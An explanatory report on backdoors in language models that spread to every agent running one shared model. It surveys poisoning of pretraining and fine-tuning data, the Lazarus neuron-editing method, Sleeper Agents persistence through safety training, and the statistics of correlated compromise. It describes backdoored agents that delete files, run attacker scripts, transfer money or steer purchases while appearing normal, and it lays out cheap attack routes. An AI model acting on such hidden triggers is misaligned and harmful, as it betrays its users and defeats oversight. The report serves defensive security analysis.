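# Backdoors shared by many AI agents that run on one compromised language model

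## What does it mean for many agents to share one backdoor?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model do something an attacker chose in advance when a particular signal appears. Until then, the model behaves normally. In a chatbot, the direct result is only text. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, send messages or change files, so a backdoor in an agent can lead to a deleted archive or a stolen password. If an organisation runs hundreds of agents on one model and that model has a backdoor, every agent has it too.

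Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on the same model. Of these, 600 write and test code, 300 read and answer email, and 100 review what the others produce. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. All 1,000 agents use the same weights. They do different jobs because each kind of agent has a different harness, the software around the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines a harness as the layer that prepares what the model reads, manages its memory, exposes and executes its tools, supplies its credentials and applies any approval rules. The coding harness provides a command line and a repository, the email harness provides a mailbox, and the reviewing harness might provide only permission to read.

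Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and the company's 1,000 instances make up its fleet. When work piles up, the company can start another 500. Engineers call this horizontal scaling, which means adding capacity by running more instances on the same model. Because the weights have not changed, nobody has a reason to examine them again.

Every instance runs the same cycle, which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, set out formally. At each step the harness gives the model a context: its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the record of the task so far. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The harness executes the call, often with the same privileges as the human user, adds the result to the context, and the cycle starts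 again. In symbols,

$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k), \qquad o_k = E(a_k), \qquad c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the context at step $k$, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $a_k$ is the action it chooses, $E$ is the component that executes tool calls, $o_k$ is the result, and $\oplus$ means "append". In the invented company the contexts differ from instance to instance all day long. The function $f_\theta$ is the same one a thousand times over.

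### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Matsuoka writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches, one malicious and one benign. In condensed notation:

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = T(s)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s), \qquad s = (x, e, m, h).$$

The left side is the probability that the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The situation consists of the current input $x$, the system's surroundings $e$ (for instance, retrieved documents and tool descriptions), its persistent memory $m$ and the state of its harness $h$. $T$ is the trigger predicate, a test on those four parts that equals 1 for yes and 0 for no, so only one of the two terms on the right counts at a time. The agent does its ordinary work when $T$ is 0 and produces the payload, the behaviour the attacker wanted, when $T$ is 1.

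Syros and colleagues measure two rates that describe how well such a backdoor works for an attacker. The attack success rate is the probability that the model emits the payload, in a form the harness accepts, when the trigger is present. The false-trigger rate is the probability that it emits the payload on input without the trigger. An attacker wants a success rate near one and a false-trigger rate near zero, with no visible loss of skill at ordinary tasks.

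A trigger can be a rare string of characters or something that looks ordinary. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives all its agents a fixed system prompt, a block of standing instructions supplied by the harness, which includes the user's name, location and network address. Its triggers include a location field that reads "Reykjavik" and a network address within a certain range. Matsuoka adds dates, combinations of ordinary subject terms, the presence of a particular tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. The choice of trigger affects how many instances in a fleet it can reach. A field in the system prompt can hold the same value in hundreds of instances at once, whereas a phrase in an email reaches only the instances that read it.

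Payloads vary too. Syros and colleagues distinguish payloads that wreck the task, for example by deleting the files the agent was working on, from payloads that run alongside it. In the second case, the agent still finishes its job and the user sees a normal result.

Because $T$ can depend on $h$, agents with identical weights may behave differently. Syros and colleagues tested two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with three coding harnesses and three payloads, and reached success rates of up to 96.2 per cent. They could make one backdoor work across several harnesses or bind it to a single one. If the backdoor were bound to the coding harness, the invented company's 400 email and review instances would carry the rule but never act on it. A portable backdoor could affect more instances, but how many more is a guess, because all three harnesses in the study were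 for coding. The experiments also measured how an agent responds to the trigger and did not test a running fleet.

Harm also depends on the harness. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical organisation that deploys one coding-and-operations agent on developers' laptops, on automated build machines and in cloud administration. All the instances contain the same dormant rule. Once the trigger arrives, some can only draft text, while others hold credentials that let them delete repositories and backups. So when 1,000 instances share a backdoor, all 1,000 are exposed, but the number that activate and the number of those that can do damage can both be far below 1,000.

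### What every copy carries and what it does not

People use the word "backdoor" loosely for several other attacks that can leave the same trail of tool calls. Matsuoka sorts them by where the malicious rule is located, and that location also determines which instances have the rule.

| Where the malicious rule sits | How long it lasts | Which instances it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Survives a restart and an emptied memory, and may survive further training | Every instance that runs those weights |
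| Persistent memory or a document store | As long as the store keeps the record | Instances that read that store |
| The harness: startup instructions, plug-ins, configuration | Depends on the harness, often across restarts | Instances with the same extension or settings |
| A one-time prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions inside an email, web page or tool result | Until the context ends, unless something saves the text | Instances that read the text |
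| Ordinary malware in a model's files | Like any other malware on the machine | Machines that load those files |

Running one model everywhere is enough to share a weight backdoor, but not a poisoned memory record. The record can be just as widespread if all 1,000 instances read from one memory store, but the company makes that choice separately and could give each team its own store without changing the model. The company would also have to repair the two faults separately, replacing the weights to remove the backdoor and rebuilding the memory to remove the malicious record.

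A prompt injection and a backdoor trigger can arrive in the same email, but the injection contains the malicious instruction and can work on a clean model. The trigger may contain no instruction. It may have no effect on a model without the backdoor, and a person who read the email might see nothing wrong with it. The distinction is less clear when an agent saves an injected instruction to memory and retrieves it weeks later. Matsuoka treats that as a dormant implant stored in memory rather than in the model's weights.

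Malware in a model file is the case most likely to cause confusion, because a company that installs one infected package on every server compromises all of them. But the malware works by conventional means: some file formats can execute code while the software loads the model, before it produces any text. The same weights from a clean package would be harmless, and security tools made for ordinary software find this kind of attack more easily than a backdoor in the weights. A malicious template falls between the two cases. A model usually comes with small text files, including a template that arranges a conversation before the model reads it, and an attacker can alter that template without changing the weights. Anyone who downloads the model then gets the malicious template too.

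The weights are not necessarily an attacker's best target. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for testing backdoors in agents that work in several steps, covers four agent settings with both open and closed models. It concludes that backdoors are "primarily workflow-level phenomena", and memory is among the routes of attack. This is a good reason not to worry only about weights. It is less relevant to scale, because a workflow-level attack reaches a whole fleet only if the fleet shares the workflow or the memory, while a weight backdoor is present wherever the model runs.

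### One endpoint, many copies, many descendants

Agents can share a model in three ways, and the certainty that they share its backdoor is not the same in each.

In a hosted arrangement, every agent sends its requests to one endpoint, a network address behind which a provider runs the model. The company never holds the weights and cannot examine them. If the provider swaps in a compromised model, every agent that calls the endpoint gets it at the next request, including the agents of other customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, an early and very broad survey of models that serve as the basis for many applications, already raised a version of this concern. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes such a model as a possible single point of failure for data privacy, and its provider as a possible single point of trust. (A dishonest provider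 hardly needs a backdoor for simple data theft, as Matsuoka points out, since it receives the prompts anyway.)

Alternatively, the company downloads the weights and runs its own copies. It might put the coding agents on one group of servers, the email agents on another and the reviewers in a different country. A crash on one server then leaves the others running, and an intruder who steals one machine's password may not get into the rest. Separate networks and credentials also limit what the payload can reach. For example, a copy with no network connection cannot send secrets out on its own. But the separation doesn't remove a weight backdoor, because every server runs the same weights. Given the same context, each copy computes essentially the same probabilities. Two copies with the same backdoor may still act differently in a given case, because agents usually pick their words partly at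 random from those probabilities.

Developers can derive a new model from a base model by training it further on their own data, merging it with another model, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or using its outputs to train a smaller "student" (distillation). The new model's weights differ from those of the base, so a backdoor in the base may survive intact, weaken or disappear. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a large model's exploitable defects could pass silently to every student distilled from it. The paper covers weakness to hostile inputs in general, so it supports the idea of inheritance but does not show that any particular planted backdoor survives distillation. A backdoor that somebody adds to a derivative does not spread to the base model or to other derivatives of the clean base.

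A company can therefore overestimate the diversity of its models, since three models with different names and suppliers may all derive from the same earlier model. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines "model monoculture" broadly, to cover agents that share a base model, a training heritage or even a prompt. This definition suits the blind spots and biases that the framework addresses. But including shared prompts makes it too broad for backdoors in the weights, because two unrelated models with the same prompt have no weights in common.

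The agents don't have to communicate in any of these arrangements. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components, such as the email agent and the coding agent, fail for one shared reason. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, notes that agents can become dependent on one another through a shared model, prompt, retriever or poisoned source "without explicit collusion". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists correlated failures as a possible result of training agents in the same way. The term "distributed backdoor" can mislead here because *Collaborative Shadows* (2025) uses it for an attack that works through the collaboration between agents, whereas here each agent contains the complete rule. The same paper observed in October 2025 that research on agent backdoors was still largely confined to single agents.

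### The threat as one published list describes it

The most direct published statement of the problem is an entry in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), which lists 193 main threats in response to a request for information from NIST, the United States standards institute. According to entry RWA_2_2, "Shared LLM Backdoor Amplification Through Multi-Agent Reuse", organisations often use one model for several agents because this is cheaper and more consistent. If training left a backdoor in that model, the triggers affect every agent that uses it.

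The entry calls this "N-to-1 amplification where one backdoored model compromises N agents", and later "1-to-N backdoor propagation". Both labels describe one model shared by N agents. "N-to-1" counts from the agents to the model they depend on, but "1-to-N" is clearer because the compromise spreads from the model to the agents. Nguyen and colleagues also say that AutoGen and CrewAI, two software frameworks for building teams of agents, frequently reuse one underlying model across agents to save money, and that agents built with the LangChain framework commonly do so too, but they give no figures. A neighbouring entry, RWA_2_3, notes that a model an organisation has fine-tuned for itself may serve several agents and outlast many redeployments of them, and any backdoor in it lasts as long.

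Two of the entry's claims need correction. The claim that the backdoor affects all agents "simultaneously" is true of exposure but not necessarily of action, because each instance still has to encounter the trigger. The claim that dedicated models isolate a backdoor to one agent is right only if the other agents' models have different weights that don't contain the backdoor. If a company gives each of its 1,000 agents a private server and a private copy of the same compromised download, all 1,000 agents share the backdoor.

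The way Nguyen and colleagues made the list may help to explain the slip. They first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to find threats in it and to state why each one differs from the risks of a single system. Such a prompt encourages contrasts between shared and dedicated models. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the roughly 1,700 resulting candidates for plausibility and accuracy before the list was cut to 193 main items. The literature survey meant to check each threat was still under way when the paper appeared. RWA_2_2 is therefore an argument. It is sound for agents with identical weights, but nobody ran a fleet of agents to measure how many would respond.

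## How does one poisoned model end up behind many agents?

The hypothetical company's 1,000 agents use a model that another organisation built and a third party may have adapted. The company connected this model to its own harnesses. Anyone who handled the model or its training data before then could have added a backdoor, and the company would have received it as part of the weights. A backdoor added early can reach more deployments than one added late, but it has to survive more retraining.

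A developer first trains a base model on text, much of it from the public web, in a long stage called pretraining. The developer then post-trains the model, training it further on smaller, selected data so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and uses tools. Other people make derivatives of the released model and publish them in a registry, a store of model files such as the public site Hugging Face. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoors in agents, that people who run agents on their own hardware often use one of these derivatives instead of the original release.

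Matsuoka names possible sources of a backdoor at nearly every step, including the developer, a later fine-tuner, anyone who merges or compresses the model, and a compromised distribution service. To compare their reach, suppose a hypothetical base model has 20 derivatives, 50 organisations run each derivative, and each organisation has 1,000 instances.

| Point of entry | Who could introduce the backdoor | Instances that could inherit it |
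|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text gets into the training collection | Up to 1,000,000, and more if other developers use the same text |
| Base model | The developer, an insider or an intruder who can change the weights | Up to 1,000,000 |
| One derivative | The fine-tuner, a supplier of fine-tuning data, the author of a merge, whoever compresses the model | Up to 50,000 |
| Registry | The distributor, or an intruder who replaces a file | Those that fetch the altered file, up to 50,000 for one derivative |
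| An organisation's own model store | An employee or intruder who can change the stored weights | 1,000 |
| Harness | The maintainer of a plug-in, or whoever configures the harness | Instances with that harness, though the malicious rule is then outside the weights |
| Running instance | Whoever controls the server | Instances on that server |

A backdoor in the base model reaches the full million only if it survives in all 20 derivatives. At the harness stage, *BackdoorAgent* tested a GPT-based model and found that triggers persisted through later steps in 77.97 per cent of attacks on memory, 60.28 per cent of attacks on tools and 43.58 per cent of attacks on planning. These rates measure persistence within one agent's workflow, not spread to other organisations.

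### Poisoned text in the pretraining data

Pretraining data is the entry point open to the most people, since anyone can publish a web page. Earlier researchers assumed an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the text, for example 0.1 per cent. In a collection of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), that is 260 million tokens, more than most attackers could insert.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by training models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The researchers trained each size on an amount of text suited to it, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the text, each pairing a trigger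 phrase with gibberish. They ran each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. After the trigger, the models produced gibberish. The perplexity of their output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means noticeable damage. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. So the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may not grow with model size, at least in the range tested.

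The figure of 250 applies to only one payload, gibberish, which is probably much easier to learn than a valid command in the format a harness accepts. Souly and colleagues also measured these models during pretraining, before any post-training had turned them into assistants. In a second set of experiments, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, which supports the general pattern, though neither payload is an action that could harm anyone through an agent.

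Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the attack from pretraining to a working agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then post-trained every model on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker planting it.

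The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. It covers the more effective of two poisoning designs, the one in which the documents stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose.

| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

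All three sizes trained on the same amounts of text and poison, so the larger models were more susceptible to an equal dose. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. On a set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models never produced the payload. Their general test scores after pretraining were within one point of a clean model's at every size.

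The 92.7 per cent needs care, because it doesn't mean that 927 of 1,000 instances would act the first time they met the trigger. If $p_j$ is the chance that a single attempt on prompt $j$ produces the payload, the reported figure is the average of

$$1-(1-p_j)^{32}$$

over all prompts. An average of 92.7 per cent is possible if every prompt has a single-attempt chance of about 8 per cent. It is equally possible if the payload appears every time on 92.7 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. For the rare string, the corresponding range is from about 0.35 to 10.5 per cent. Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by the fact that a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and an attacker may need only one success. For the fate of a whole fleet, the single-attempt rate is the more useful number.

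Hu and colleagues also used much more poisoned text than Souly. A tenth of a per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. At their lowest rate, 0.0005 per cent, they used about 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly's amount, and the largest model's success rate stayed above zero. That does not show that 250 documents would produce a dependable backdoor in an agent.

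Both studies start with the poison already in the training data. Hu and colleagues inserted their documents into FineWeb, a prepared collection of web text, so the documents skipped the filtering that might have removed them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often an outsider's pages would get through a developer's filters, which probably differs between developers.

### Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data

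Teaching a model to act as an agent takes far less data than pretraining, and far fewer people produce that data. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who supplies the data or does the fine-tuning. One of their data sets, for a shopping agent, has about 350 training samples. In one attack, the agent searched for only one brand when asked for sneakers. In another, the agent translated correctly but always used the attacker's preferred translation tool.

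BadAgent, also from 2024, is another attack on the agent's planning stage. *BackdoorAgent* classifies it as requiring access to the model's internals and rates its stealth as low. The attacker would have to be someone like a fine-tuner or a model supplier, not a stranger posting web pages.

Souly and colleagues also tested poisoned fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Adding plenty of clean data to a contaminated data set is therefore not a reliable way to make it safe. The resulting backdoor reaches only users of the fine-tuned model, but if the company fine-tunes one model for all its coding agents, it reaches all 600 instances.

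### Changing a finished model

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need to poison any training data. Zeng and colleagues developed a method, Lazarus, that plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons. In this context, a neuron is a small computing unit inside a layer of the model. The layers that Zeng and colleagues edited add up the contributions of their neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\,w_n.$$

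Here $h$ is the layer's input, $a_n(h)$ is how active neuron $n$ is for that input, and $w_n$ is the pattern the neuron adds to the result. In a model with 8 billion parameters, one layer can have more than 12,000 neurons, and some contribute almost nothing to ordinary work. Lazarus repurposes a few of these so that they stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears. Each one then pushes the model towards one token of the payload.

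The choice of nearly idle neurons explains why normal behaviour changes so little. Zeng and colleagues measure the change in the model's next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Let $\kappa$ be the average divergence that results from switching the chosen neurons off. Under the conditions of their theorem, the edited model's predictions on the covered trigger-free inputs differ from the original's by an average total variation distance of at most

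$$\sqrt{\kappa/2}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. In two of the three models tested, switching off 128 suitable neurons kept the average divergence below 0.001, for which the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The theorem requires that the model's internal numbers separate triggered from ordinary inputs cleanly. Tests on new tasks showed that they often do.

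The number of neurons the attack needs depends on the length of the payload. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* gives ten, while Zeng and colleagues write "fewer than ten", and both can be right. The main experiments used a harmless payload that prints a short message and needed seven neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B and six in Qwen3.6-27B. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* links the figure of ten to a separate demonstration on the Nemotron model. In that demonstration, an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns, met a "connection refused" error, and issued a command to download and run an outside script.

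In the main experiments, 23 recorded agent sessions were enough to fit the seven neurons in Nemotron, and the edited model predicted the complete payload in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test sessions. The larger Qwen model was harder to compromise, with a rate of 51.0 per cent using 23 sessions and 83.7 per cent using 2,393. The researchers did not observe the payload without the trigger in either model.

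They mostly tested prediction, though, rather than letting the agents act. For each token of the payload, they gave the model the preceding tokens and checked whether it predicted the next one. An agent working freely might deviate from the payload before completing the command. The edits may have slightly reduced the model's ordinary skill. On 88 command-line tasks, the clean Qwen model solved 41 and each edited version solved 37, but with only one attempt per task, the gap may be due to chance.

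The result on command formats matters more for a fleet with several harnesses. Zeng and colleagues made one edit meant to work across formats and tested it with three coding agents. It succeeded in 74.8 per cent of cases with one agent and 26.2 per cent with another, although the training data included both of their formats. With a third agent, whose format was not in the training data, the rate was 40.0 per cent. A single altered file can therefore affect agents that its author did not prepare for, but the success rate varies between agents.

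The attacker must be able to change the model's weights before deployment. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as ways to get that access, so models developed in-house are also exposed. Attackers may need less skill than before. In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, found the central idea behind the technique without step-by-step direction. Microsoft's researchers then spent months formalising and testing the idea.

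### What survives when somebody adapts the model

A backdoor in a base model is much less useful to an attacker if ordinary fine-tuning removes it. The best-known evidence that a backdoor can last is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Zeng and colleagues summarise it as showing that backdoors inserted by fine-tuning persisted through further safety training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave safely.

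Hu and colleagues confirm this for an agent and for poison that enters much earlier. In their 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first round of clean post-training, 91.3 per cent after training on safety preferences, and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning, in which the model practised command-line tasks and received rewards for correct results. The rate was low straight after pretraining, so a buyer who tested only the base model could easily have missed the backdoor. At that stage the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents work, and the backdoor became usable once the clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

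The absence of the trigger from clean training data can't fully explain such persistence. Training corrects what a model does on the inputs it trains on, so one might expect a backdoor to survive if its trigger never appears. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* describes a counterexample from Imperial College London, where researchers made speech-to-text models produce text of the attacker's choice whenever a particular person spoke. With the actor Judi Dench as the target, Whisper-medium replaced her words about nine times in ten. The researchers then retrained the model on ordinary clean audio, and the backdoor almost disappeared, even though the new audio did not have to include the target's voice.

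However, a Qwen audio model kept much of its backdoor after the same retraining. The backdoored Whisper had also made nearly twice as many transcription errors as the original on one standard test. Perhaps the attack disturbed parts of Whisper that ordinary transcription depends on, and retraining overwrote the backdoor while repairing them. If so, a Lazarus edit should survive retraining better, because it occupies neurons that the model hardly uses for ordinary work. This is a guess, because the main Lazarus experiments did not include fine-tuning an edited model afterwards.

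The same speech study shows another way for a fleet to share a backdoor, through a compromised speech model. The researchers gave agents in a simulated bank transcripts containing a false request to transfer 5,000 dollars. Claude Haiku agents made the transfer about half the time and Claude Opus agents about four times in five, although nobody had tampered with the agents' own models. If the invented company's agents all took spoken instructions through one compromised speech model, replacing their main language model would not help.

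Further training on clean text can weaken a text model's backdoor too. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a rule from them. *Sleeper Agents* showed that safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but this result shows that a backdoor can fade with further training. An organisation therefore cannot tell whether a backdoor has survived just from knowing that it fine-tuned the model.

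Adapting a model can even activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a 2026 attack that works only if the victim adapts the model by prompt learning and the attacker's trigger then appears in an input. Prompt learning customises a model for a new task with little computation. On one test before adaptation, the attack succeeded on 0.10 per cent of triggered images, the same rate as for a clean model. After adaptation, the rate was close to 99 per cent on standard tests. Two of the six defences the researchers tried, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified every poisoned model as clean.

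BadBone tested the attack on image models, and it may not carry over to language-model agents. The attack also depends on the victim using prompt learning and following the provider's recommended way of matching the old model's labels to the new task. The attacker needs a fair idea of that task too. In one case where the guess was poor, the trigger still worked, but the customised model was close to useless at the task. Under those conditions, checking the downloaded model before customisation gives little assurance about the customised one.

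The evidence is weaker still for merging and distillation. None of these experiments merged a poisoned language model with a clean one or trained a student on a poisoned model's outputs, so the following is inference. Averaging the weights of two models would shrink an edit present in only one of them, perhaps enough to disable it. A student trained only on outputs produced without the trigger has no direct example of the payload to copy. But if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that also occurs in the training prompts, some outputs could contain the payload, and the student would learn from them.

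Suppose the invented company now fine-tunes one base model separately for its coding, email and reviewing agents. If the base model had a backdoor, it might still work in the 600 coding agents, be weaker in the 300 email agents and be gone from the 100 reviewing agents. The company would have to test all three models to find out.

### The attacker pays once

An attacker who breaks into 1,000 separately secured computers has to do at least some work for each. With a backdoored model, the organisations that adopt the model do the copying themselves. If planting the backdoor costs $C$, then

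$$\text{cost per exposed instance}=\frac{C}{\sum_i s_i n_i},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of instances that organisation $i$ runs, and $s_i$ is 1 if the backdoor survives in that organisation's version of the model and 0 if it does not. Take the invented supply chain again and suppose that planting costs 10,000 dollars. If one organisation with 1,000 instances adopts the model, each exposed instance costs the attacker 10 dollars. If the backdoor survives in 5 of the 20 derivatives, it reaches 250,000 instances at 4 cents each. The attacker does no more work in the second case than in the first.

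The experiments suggest that the technical part of $C$ can be small. Souly's 250 documents were enough for models of very different sizes, and Lazarus needs only some use of the model and a few hundred small adjustments to the edited neurons, not a full training run. Later steps can also take little effort. The payload that Hu and colleagues studied fetches a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the model again. If the trigger is a common request, such as buying sneakers, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it because, as Yang and colleagues note, users set off the backdoor themselves.

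The formula leaves out how hard it is to get the poisoned model adopted. The attacks that are easiest to carry out are not always the most likely to reach many agents. Someone who posts poisoned web pages needs no special access but cannot be sure which developer will collect them, if any. Someone who uploads a tampered derivative has to persuade people to choose it over many others. An insider at a large developer could be nearly certain of wide adoption, but would risk being caught through colleagues or access records and then prosecuted.

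### Has anyone used one against real victims?

These researchers and security companies describe no confirmed case of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a deployed language model. Help Net Security reported that when Microsoft published Lazarus, it had not seen any attacker use the technique. The outlet also found no record of BadBone in deployed systems. In Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*, Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera Systems, says manipulated weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. Most of the supply-chain incidents he sees affect developers' everyday tools and public software packages. Lee is informed about the subject but has a commercial interest in it, because his company sells network segmentation, which he recommends in the same interview.

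Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 for an event in which a dormant implant spreads through many agents and then causes destruction across them. He found public examples of several parts of this sequence, but none of the whole sequence.

The closest thing to a real release was a 2023 demonstration that a tampered model could get into a public registry. Researchers at the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an openly available language model, to give a chosen falsehood, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues cite the case because the edited model still performed normally on standard tests.

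Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", although he agreed that the research warrants preparation. His caution is fair, since no such attack is known. But that is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary malware. A backdoor whose trigger has never appeared causes no incident to investigate, and one that has acted can leave the same log of commands as a prompt injection. Investigators who examine the log but not the model's weights could blame a hostile email and put the same model back into service.

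## How does the damage change as more copies are added?

When a company moves all its agents to one model, the average number of compromised agents stays the same, but either all of them are compromised or, more likely, none are. Whether this is better or worse for the company depends on how total damage grows with the number of compromised agents.

The invented company could run its 1,000 agents in two ways. In the shared fleet, all the agents run one model. In the separate fleet, each agent runs its own model, and each model comes from a different developer with no connection to the others. No company would do this, but it shows what complete independence would mean. Each model is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor (nobody has measured the real figure). An agent counts as compromised if its model has the backdoor, so the number of compromised agents is an upper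 limit on how many would act when the trigger arrives.

### The average and the spread

Let $X_i$ equal 1 if agent $i$ is compromised and 0 if it is not, and let $K$ be the total over all $N$ agents. Each $X_i$ has the average value $p$, the chance of compromise. Averages add up even when the quantities depend on one another, so

$$E[K]=Np.$$

With $N=1{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, the average is 10 compromised agents in both fleets.

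The variance, which measures how far results spread around the average, does depend on how the agents are related. It includes a term for every pair of agents:

$$\operatorname{Var}(K)=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=Np(1-p)\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's state gives no information about the other's, and 1 if the two are always in the same state. The variance is therefore $Np(1-p)$ for the separate fleet and $N^2p(1-p)$ for the shared fleet. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3.1 agents for the separate fleet and 99.5 for the shared one.

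| Agents | Average number compromised | Standard deviation, separate models | Standard deviation, one shared model | Chance of at least one compromise, separate | Chance of at least one compromise, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 99.5 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 995 | almost 100% | 1% |

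If the company starts another 500 instances of its shared model, the chance of a compromise is still 1 per cent, but a compromise would affect 1,500 agents instead of 1,000. Adding 500 separate models would instead make it even more certain that a few agents are compromised. A company that cares most about having no compromised agents is much better off with one model.

The worst outcomes differ greatly between the two fleets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists, measures them by expected shortfall, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 5 per cent, that average is about 17 compromised agents in the separate fleet and 200 in the shared one. The shared fleet's average is 200 because all 1,000 of its agents are compromised in a fifth of those outcomes.

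Nagaraj and Lee prove that a larger fleet doesn't dilute this risk. In their example, a shock that hits every agent has a 3 per cent chance of occurring and does 1 unit of harm to each. Each agent also suffers unrelated harm of 0.15 units on average. The expected harm per agent is 0.18 units, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases approaches

$$\frac{0.03}{0.05}\times 1+0.15=0.75$$

units as the fleet grows. Without the common shock, it falls towards 0.15. Their simulation of up to 2,048 agents gave 0.752. This confirms the algebra, but all the inputs are illustrative and no real agents took part.

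### Agents that are only partly alike

Many shared faults affect some agents and not others, so $\rho$ often lies between 0 and 1. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods and one that acts as chief investment officer. If all of them run on one base model, its errors could turn an apparent spread across 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". Even then, $\rho$ would still be below 1, because the agents call ordinary calculation programs that give different results whatever the model does. *The Self Driving Portfolio* places the danger mainly in the steps where a language model judges the results.

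Even a weak correlation matters in a large fleet, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. For the company's 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4 agents, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 31.6. Dividing the variance formula by $N^2$ gives the variance of the compromised share of the fleet:

$$\operatorname{Var}(K/N)=p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho\right].$$

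The first term in the brackets shrinks as the fleet grows, and the second does not.

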